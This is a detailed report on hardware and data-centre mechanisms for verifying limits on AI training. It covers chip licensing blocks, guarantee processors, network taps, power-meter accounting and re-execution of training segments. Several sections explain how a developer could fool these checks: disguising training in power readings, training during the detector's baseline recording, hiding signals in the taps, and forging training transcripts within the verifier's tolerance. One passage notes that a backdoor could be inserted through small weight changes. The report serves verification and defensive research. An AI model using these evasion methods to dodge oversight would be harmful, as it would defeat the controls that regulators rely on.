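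Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. The authoriser can therefore disable a chip by no longer issuing licences, without having to send an "off" signal that might not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building.

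Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. The area estimate is as follows:

- 9,000 logic gates × 4 transistors = 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block
- 40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ the H100's 80 billion transistors = 0.5 per cent

This treats a share of transistors as a share of area, which is only roughly right. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave room for protection against physical attacks, but tripling the size of every block would raise the total to only 1.5 per cent. The main design's blocks store only a public key, so the design is less exposed than Ansari suggests to attacks that read a secret from a chip's power use. Voltage attacks remain a concern, though an attacker would have to make them work on thousands of separate circuits.

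That repetition is the design's main strength, because an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and the features on advanced chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocks a handful has not defeated it.

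Having 10,000 blocks does not protect against a flaw in the licence check, because every block would share it. A thief with the authoriser's signing key could also license every chip that accepts it. Petrie therefore suggests splitting the key among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips and mixing several kinds of block.

One kind of block uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence must supply 50 of these bits, which the block picks at random. After five years, past licences would have revealed at most half of the secret, so an attacker would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. Trying all 33 million combinations at one a second would take about a year.

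The blocks can limit how much work a chip does, but they do not record what that work is. An auditor could add up the licences to get a ceiling on a cluster's use, but could not tell one large training run from many small jobs. Petrie suggests that later versions could log the chip's work or permit only approved models.

Renewing licences would also send data out of the building. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would export about 160 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal. The owner of an isolated data centre might object, because random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets.

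Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had made a chip with these blocks or tested the design against physical attacks. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, so a finished version is unlikely by the end of 2026.

### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) moves the checking to a separate processor. The AI chip, its memory and a simpler "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on FlexHEG.

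*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this position on the data path an interlock. With an interlock, the verifier does not have to trust the AI chip to report its own work. The guarantee processor still needs to be trustworthy, but it is simple enough for its makers to publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

FlexHEG could enforce more kinds of rule than the other two designs. A guarantee processor could keep the FLOP receipts described above and block any step that would take a model over its limit. It could pause training until the model has taken a required test. It could also limit a cluster's size by encrypting everything the chip sends and giving the keys only to approved chips. It could repeat some of the chip's arithmetic to catch false results. Double-checking one of the 192 main computing units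 on a Blackwell chip would take about half a per cent of the chip's computing power.

Some rules depend on facts that a processor cannot detect. For example, searching a program for security holes involves the same calculation whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

The processor must keep up with the data it inspects. Ansari says the published literature has not addressed the effect on performance, but Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate it for encryption, which takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second on an H100's fast links would require about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, about 11 per cent. Dedicated circuits could reduce these figures. The estimates leave out the delay caused by inspecting the data, which is still an open question.

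The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. Sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in the walls, would detect a break-in and trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. A system meant to prevent forbidden work, not just report it, must also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The enclosure has to provide this protection while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

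False alarms could be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, a cluster of 16,000 would have about 160 a year, or three a week, and each alarm could destroy a chip worth $30,000.

Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the US government's highest rating for physical protection, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still expect states could defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If attackers get past the enclosure and its processor, they control the whole chip, whereas defeating one of Petrie's security blocks gains them almost nothing.

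Of the three designs, only FlexHEG has a purpose-built demonstration. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a proof of concept then under construction from off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention another prototype, which measures power use at high resolution. Neither is a secure chip, and Ansari reported in 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full design.

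### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. Several have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; denying customers cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
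| Near-term | Recognising AI training that someone disguises; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registers; commercial attestation; limits on cluster size outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires research and development | On-chip FLOP meters; attestation of whole workloads; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG reports; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
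| Speculative | Approval of training runs by several parties' cryptographic keys; linking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Ansari's main finding, based on these ratings, is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Four of the six mechanisms that Ansari places at the core of a treaty system (FLOP meters, proof of training, FlexHEG reports and off-switches) still require research. The other two, physical inspection and supply-chain controls, are closer to use. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and secret government or company projects may be further ahead.

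Ansari takes the development times from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take about 4 more years. The total is five and a half to eight years, so serious work begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

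Ansari expects governments to lose some of their power to require such mechanisms by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and training spreads across more sites. In the pessimistic case, even the fastest schedule would be too slow.

Petrie and Aarne similarly calculate that chips with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier development. This is weak confirmation, because Aarne worked on both estimates. The calculation relies on rapid growth in the stock of chips. Petrie cites a finding that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, it grows about 28-fold in four years, so if every new chip had a meter, chips without one would provide about 4 per cent of total computing power by then.

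But the old chips would still work, and 100,000 H100s are enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Meters on new chips are therefore better suited to enforcing rules about the most advanced models than to enforcing a permanent cap at a fixed number of FLOP.

### Who controls the off-switch

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking and claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode suggests that even proposing such controls can damage a supplier's reputation abroad.

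A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a secret or built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states will look for and that the owner cannot remove. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He distinguished such controls from optional software that owners manage themselves, like the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone.

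Petrie's design addresses part of this argument. Its thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure inside the chip, and independent experts could inspect their circuits. But the authoriser's key is still a single point of failure. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out.

Governments could also abuse a switch that works as intended. Ansari warns that remote disablement would give chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over every country that imports chips. The IAEA has no comparable ability to turn off a reactor. Within a country, officials could use the same control against political opponents or independent researchers. Large AI companies might also influence the rules to keep out competitors.

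Supporters reply that no single government needs to hold this power. The 2024 FlexHEG proposal would make chips accept new rules only if an agreed number of parties signed them. Owners who rejected later restrictions could also return their chips at any time to a permanent basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size.

Shared control works differently for licences that expire, because a party can switch chips off by doing nothing. If five states hold keys and all five must sign each licence, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If three signatures are enough, a shutdown takes three refusals. If two are enough, it takes four, but two allies can more easily license each other's forbidden work. A treaty could make shutdowns less likely by requiring many signatures for a new restriction and few for a routine renewal. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs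 and no settled answer to what should happen when a party does not respond.

Publishing the designs would help outsiders look for hidden functions, though they would still have to check that the manufactured chips matched the designs. In FlexHEG's original vision, chips would enforce agreed rules automatically and send nothing to any authority, which would not know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues now consider this probably infeasible for early versions. Chips cannot check compliance with every rule by themselves, and nobody should trust a new enclosure without occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

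The remaining option is to build chips that report on their use but cannot block it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives states no new coercive power. It also avoids much of Nvidia's objection, and Nvidia now plans to require some foreign customers to run reporting software. However, new firmware could turn a reporting chip into an enforcing one, since the guarantee processor already sits on the data path. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could technically restrict what future updates contain. They suggest leaving out any mechanism that forces owners to install updates, though an owner who refused one might also miss security fixes.

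## Observing a data centre from outside its chips

A verifier who does not trust the chips' own reports can monitor their cables and power supply instead. Requests, answers and files travel over the cables, and every operation uses energy, so separate devices can gather evidence without relying on the chips' manufacturer. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers could attach some of these devices to existing AI chips, even insecure ones, but the strongest versions of the network tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

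Monitoring devices can also be much simpler than AI chips, which makes them easier to secure. The most detailed design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors from its own suppliers, plus a few optical parts simple enough for both to inspect.

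### Where the network tap sits

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. AI data centres have backend links, which carry intermediate results between chips and to storage, and frontend links, which carry requests, answers and files in and out. Cankaya puts the taps on the frontend links because backend links carry far more data, which makes them expensive to tap, and their data consists mostly of numbers that mean little without the text they came from.

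Each tap sits at the boundary of a "pod", a group of a few hundred chips that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. This suits inference, because a pod can answer requests by itself. A large training run needs constant traffic between pods, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the backend links as well. Engineers do not yet know whether simple optical splitters work reliably at backend speeds.

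Even frontend taps could help rule out a large training run. A pod of 400 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about two years to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. To finish sooner, a developer would have to combine several pods. If the backend links between them were cut, the pods would have to send their updates over the tapped frontend network.

The tap handles a user's request as follows:

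1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it over the frontend link. The tap receives a copy of both, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap takes a hash of each group of data packets without interpreting the contents. It adds no timestamp, because the last digits could conceal a message. The prover and verifier each note when the hash arrives.
3. The tap sends the signed hashes out over a fibre that splits in two, so that both sides receive the same ones.
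4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the plain data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each series of hashes represents.

The hashes don't reveal anything about the request to the verifier, but they commit the prover to the original data, because different data would produce a different hash. The verifier can pick hashes at random and ask the prover to submit the matching data to a secure evaluation environment inside the data centre. The verifier can do this months later with better software, so a prover who cheats has to anticipate future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

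Cankaya adds an optional check on what the machines hold in memory. The verifier fills a pod's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. Reading from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while reading from even a very fast disk takes about 3,000, so a slow response suggests that the data is stored elsewhere and that something undeclared occupies the memory. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, during which the pod could do no other work.

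### How two devices check each other

The verifier worries that a tap supplied by the prover would ignore forbidden traffic, while the prover worries that one supplied by the verifier would send out trade secrets. Cankaya proposes having independently made devices perform the same calculation and comparing the results. Ideally, each tap would contain several very simple processors from different suppliers, all hashing the same traffic. If one sent part of a model's weights in place of a hash, its output would not match the others or the prover's own calculation.

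Comparing the hashes would not catch a malicious device that sends correct hashes but hides a message in the brightness, colour or timing of the light that carries them. The prover therefore runs a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on in batches or at random moments. This removes the hidden message, but it also lets the prover alter the hashes. To prevent that, an optical splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

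Both sides have to trust the splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

### What the equipment may cost

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 per chip, 16,000 H100s cost $480 million, so the system would have to cost less than $48 million, or $3,000 per chip, and ideally less than $300 per chip.

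These are targets based on what governments and companies might accept, and nobody has built a full system to test them against. Cankaya's separate cost estimate for frontend taps assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times what users' requests and the answers to them would produce if the chips were fully occupied. The real mix of traffic entering and leaving AI data centres is still an open question. The design is also meant to be installed within weeks or months, using parts already on the market.

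### Accounting for compute with a power meter

Taps record what goes in and out of a pod, but the chips could also do work that produces little traffic. A power meter can help detect this, because hidden work uses energy. Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for checking a register of jobs and showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. With a meter, the verifier estimates the cluster's total work from its energy use, subtracts the declared jobs and investigates the remainder. The verifier must also test whether the declared jobs ran, usually by repeating parts of them.

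At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 16,000 H100s performs about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the verifier's estimate of the total is off by up to 5 per cent, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could go unexplained, which is a quarter of the European threshold and one-fortieth of the American one. But if the error is always 5 per cent in the same direction, the unexplained compute grows with time and with the number of chips. It would reach the European threshold after a year for this cluster, or after 90 days for a cluster of 65,000 chips.

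The 5 per cent error figure is plausible for a meter. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) uses a similar figure from Nvidia's documentation of its chips' built-in power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the documented figure applies to much older chips, and they use it only as a working assumption.

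Converting energy to operations is a larger source of error. Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100, the generation before the H100, and found that one operation used from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use varied by a factor of two, mainly because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers.

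A prover can exploit this variation by running the declared job on data that takes little energy to process, letting the verifier assume that the data took more, and using the energy difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues tried this by matching honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs completed all the declared work plus hidden 8-bit work equal to 19 to 41 per cent of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared 16-bit format.

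They also calculated an upper limit on the work a meter could fail to detect. The table applies their worst-case shares to the example cluster, which could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed. The last column is only illustrative, because the shares come from single A100s and their formula does not cover a whole data centre.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity | For 16,000 H100s over 90 days |
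|---|---|---|
| Energy use, and that the declared work ran in its declared number format | 116% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Also the chips' clock speed and the energy the declared work takes when repeated | 34% | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Also that hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations they tested | 7.1% | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chips were never cold and idle | 5.9% | 7.3 × 10^24 |

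The first share exceeds 100 per cent because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that anyone could train a frontier model in an 8-bit integer format. If the hidden work must also use 16-bit numbers, the first share falls to 66 per cent, still about 8 × 10^25 operations.

A power meter alone therefore isn't enough to enforce either threshold on a cluster of this size. Only the last two rows fall below the European threshold, and both depend on an assumption about what the cheat would run. Even the last row is about three times the 2.5 × 10^24 from the simple example. The second row requires the verifier to observe the clock speed, and no method for doing so is ready to use. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the declared work barely improves on the first row. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but Kimpson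 and colleagues left that for later research.

### Recognising training from power readings

Power readings also give clues about what kind of work a chip is doing. In training, the program regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Three newer studies have tested whether software like the program Ansari cited, which was 95 per cent accurate, still works when training is deliberately disguised. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using power, temperature, memory use and other readings that the chips report once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

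The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the software, which produced 20 families of disguise. When they left one family out of the training data and tested the software on it, accuracy averaged 92 per cent. On the hardest disguises, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. The method also relies on readings that pass through the owner's software, so an owner could fake them unless the chips had new protection against tampering.

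An external probe avoids faked readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

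They also tested four ways to make training look like inference, and the software recognised three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without earlier examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed normal requests with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power.

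The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time. LoRA changes too little of a model to be a likely way of training a frontier model from scratch, so the weakest result matters less for a compute threshold than for a rule against fine-tuning.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different method that does not require examples of cheating. The verifier records the power signature of each permitted job on the prover's chip and later flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson hid among normal requests, typically within three seconds.

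The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the verifier forgets to record a permitted job, the alarm usually sounds when that job runs, so somebody will notice. But if the prover secretly trains during the recording, the system learns to accept training and raises no alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run. The system still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recording and test the system with training that closely resembles permitted work.

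All of Kimpson's runs used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A data centre serving many models would also need to record far more permitted jobs.

### False alarms, leaks and hidden connections

Rare false alarms become a problem when the verifier watches thousands of chips. Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 16,000 chips each had a probe and raised false alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 1,800 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate, but the verifier could not investigate every alarm from a large cluster. It could instead look for alarms on hundreds of chips at once, since a large hidden run would need many chips for a long time.

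Each alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's system reacted the same way to hidden training and to an undeclared program unrelated to AI.

Network taps have a similar problem with attribution, because it is hard to tell who or what caused a mismatch. If the prover's data does not match a hash, the prover may have changed it, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in the equipment. A cheating prover can blame a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The working paper leaves the details of those inquiries open.

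A leak through the tap would usually show up as an output that the prover cannot reproduce. A malicious device could still leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, because the other side can see whether it failed. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, above which an investigation begins.

Power sensors can also leak secrets: Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Their sensor took 10 million readings a second, but the software worked almost as well with about 39,000. A verifier could probably use a slower sensor to reduce the risk without losing much accuracy.

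The prover might also bypass the taps with a hidden connection. Inspectors should be able to see an extra cable. To detect radio or sound signals, the verifier would install sensors around the servers, and these sensors would send out nothing except an alarm. Signals can also travel along power lines, which would need filters. Traffic leaving the pod can also be a clue, because all of it should match the declared jobs.

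Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block every hidden signal and aims to keep them below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, it would take about 200 years to smuggle out the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, which take up 800 gigabytes. But a thousand bits can encode several dozen words or word fragments, so a prover could still get answers out of a forbidden model each second. Someone could also carry the weights out on a disk, so the design needs guards who monitor everyone entering and leaving.

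### Prototypes and tests so far

Many parts of the tap system already exist for other purposes. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from the headers and timing of data packets. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody had built by June 2026. Cankaya also knew of no commercial device that hashes traffic as the taps require.

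Amodo Design, an engineering company, is comparing types of tap and has run early experiments on filling and checking memory. It also hosts the H200 with external sensors that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used. Their experiments measured real current from outside the chip, but only on one chip at a time. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight chips, using the chips' own readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same team that studied the limits of power meters, used simulated power readings for a whole data centre. It found that a single meter could detect training hidden among declared requests, but it scaled the simulated readings to those of one AI chip.

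The complete tap, in which devices from rival parties check each other, still has to be built and tested against attack. One unsolved problem is how a device should report a disagreement when a state may be trying to suppress the alarm. Baker and colleagues also list a basic gap in the research. Researchers have yet to show how a verifier could use backend traffic, the data passing between chips, to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job.

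## Checking a declared run by repeating part of it

Network taps and power meters do not show whether the declared training run produced the declared model. The most direct test is re-execution, in which the verifier repeats the work on other machines and compares the results.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. Practical schemes therefore repeat only a small part of the run.

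### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It has six steps:

1. During training, firmware stops each chip at random moments and stores a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). It gives the verifier only hashes of these files.
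3. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The developer loads the original files onto a trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The verifier picks segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
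6. If the results agree, the verifier checks the transcript against the rule, for example by adding up the FLOP or running test Y on the final weights.

The hashes on the chips link the transcript to the hardware. Without them, a developer could hand over a genuine transcript of some other, harmless run. The firmware records at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each recording.

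Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If a company owns 100,000 H100s and each stores a hash about once every ten days, examining about 770 chips a year gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reaches twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 chips a year are enough. Both estimates are for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a hash stored before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

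The scheme needs new firmware. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish it from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hashes from network taps could provide a different link to the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting these hashes for all traffic in and out of a cluster.

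### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats n segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 66 days. Repeating 0.1 per cent of that run takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform in about 8 days. The table shows what the verifier gains from this repetition if 1 per cent of the segments are false.

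| Segments in the run | Original length of each | Segments repeated | Chance of detection | Storage for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 minutes | 10 | 10% | 8 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 57 seconds | 100 | 63% | 80 petabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 6 seconds | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 800 petabytes |

The amount of repeated work is the same in every row. Detection improves because the verifier samples more places in the run, but the developer has to save more checkpoints. The weights alone take up 800 gigabytes in each checkpoint of this model. Shavit notes that the developer must also save the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, which would increase the storage roughly threefold or more.

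To save storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer keep only widely spaced checkpoints. When the verifier picks a segment, the developer repeats it on its own cluster and saves closer checkpoints. The verifier then picks a segment between those, and the two sides continue until the remaining piece is short enough to check. Because the developer produces the extra checkpoints after learning which segment the verifier picked, the verifier would need to test all of them for forgery as well as repeat the final piece.

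### Why a small chance of detection can deter

A 10 per cent chance of detection can be enough to deter what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Both Shavit and Choi et al. assume that the prover is a covert adversary.

Suppose a successful violation is worth G to the developer and getting caught costs it L. Cheating pays on average only if the chance of detection is below G / (G + L). With invented figures of $1 billion for G and $12 billion for L, the break-even point is about 8 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance of detection would make cheating unprofitable on average. If a developer falsifies five runs, each with a 10 per cent chance of detection, its chance of getting caught at least once rises to 41 per cent.

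The developer also has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

How well this works depends on the penalty. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a 10 per cent chance of paying it is an expected loss of 0.3 per cent of turnover. Some developers might accept that to release a model early, unless they also feared for their reputation. A state that expects a decisive military advantage may not mind being discovered once it has the weights. Against such a state, the verifier needs a much higher chance of detecting a violation before the run ends.

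### Why repeated runs give different numbers

Even an honest developer's segment may not match when the verifier repeats it. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip performs many additions in parallel, and their order depends on the hardware and software.

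Much of this apparent randomness is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on several types of Nvidia chip with standard software. Results from repeated runs matched to the last bit if five things stayed the same: the chip model, the exact weights, the way the chips divided the work, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Results also matched across different physical chips of the same model. Moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed intermediate results by 1 to 5 per cent.

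The only true randomness in these tests came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Few current inference programs use them. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced the real chips' results for the parts of a 4-billion-parameter model on which it was tested, so a verifier might not need the same hardware.

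Cankaya did not test training, where atomic additions are more common. Developers can avoid them, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. One common way of dividing a larger model between chips is harder to make repeatable, because the existing settings for doing so cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

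A smaller cluster creates another difficulty. A verifier with 128 chips cannot divide the work as 16,000 chips did, so it will add numbers in a different order unless its software imitates the original one. For now, the verifier of a large training run has to accept a result that is merely close:

distance between W′ and W < ε

Here W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result and ε is the tolerance. The tolerance must be large enough for honest developers to pass, but small enough that a cheat can't hide changes within it. Differences between W and W′ grow with every training step, so longer segments need a larger tolerance, which is another reason to save checkpoints often.

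A dishonest developer could use the tolerance to push the weights slightly in the same direction in every segment. Each segment would pass because the verifier starts from the developer's own earlier checkpoint, but the pushes would add up over thousands of segments. Choi and colleagues also warn that small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and that their tests would not detect it.

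Exact repeatability would remove this hiding place and most of the storage problem. The developer could keep a hash for every training step, about 32 megabytes for a million steps, and save a full checkpoint only once every 100 steps. If the verifier chose a step, the developer would recreate it from the nearest earlier checkpoint. This would save storage but take more computing time, since recreating 1,000 random steps would mean repeating about 5 per cent of the run.

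### Forged transcripts

The sampling formula works well when many segments are false, but a forger may need only one false segment. A developer that used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might want to report 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. It could carry out the beginning of a small honest run and join those checkpoints to the last ones of the real run. Only the segment at the join would then be false. A verifier that repeats 0.1 per cent of the segments at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking that segment, however many segments there are.

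Shavit's idea of repeating segments comes from proof-of-learning, which partly addresses this problem. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let owners prove that they trained a model someone else has stolen, and to check training outsourced to other people's computers. Their verifier repeats the steps in which the weights changed most, because a forged record usually contains a large jump. They argued that forging one would take at least as much computing as training the model.

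Later researchers showed otherwise. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe another team's attack, which replaces one large jump with many steps small enough to fall within the tolerance. They found it worked only with loose settings, such as checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10 per cent, which a verifier could tighten. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

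These attacks exploited both the tolerance and the predictable choice of steps. A forger who knows that the verifier will check the largest changes can make those changes genuine and keep the false ones small. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works. Jia was a lead author of both this paper and the one that proposed the scheme.

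Cheating is also harder to detect in an audit than in a dispute over who owns a model. A thief has only the finished model and wants to avoid the cost of training, while a developer under audit has the true transcript to work from and, as Shavit notes, may be willing to pay double the original cost to hide a forbidden run.

Choi and colleagues responded with proof-of-training-data, a set of tests meant to establish which data produced a model. They made two main additions to proof-of-learning.

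The developer must first derive its random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different seed. This stops a forger from choosing the starting weights or arranging the data so that training leads to a chosen result.

The verifier can also test what the model remembers. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier measures this by comparing the model's error on a piece of training data with its average error on data held back from training:

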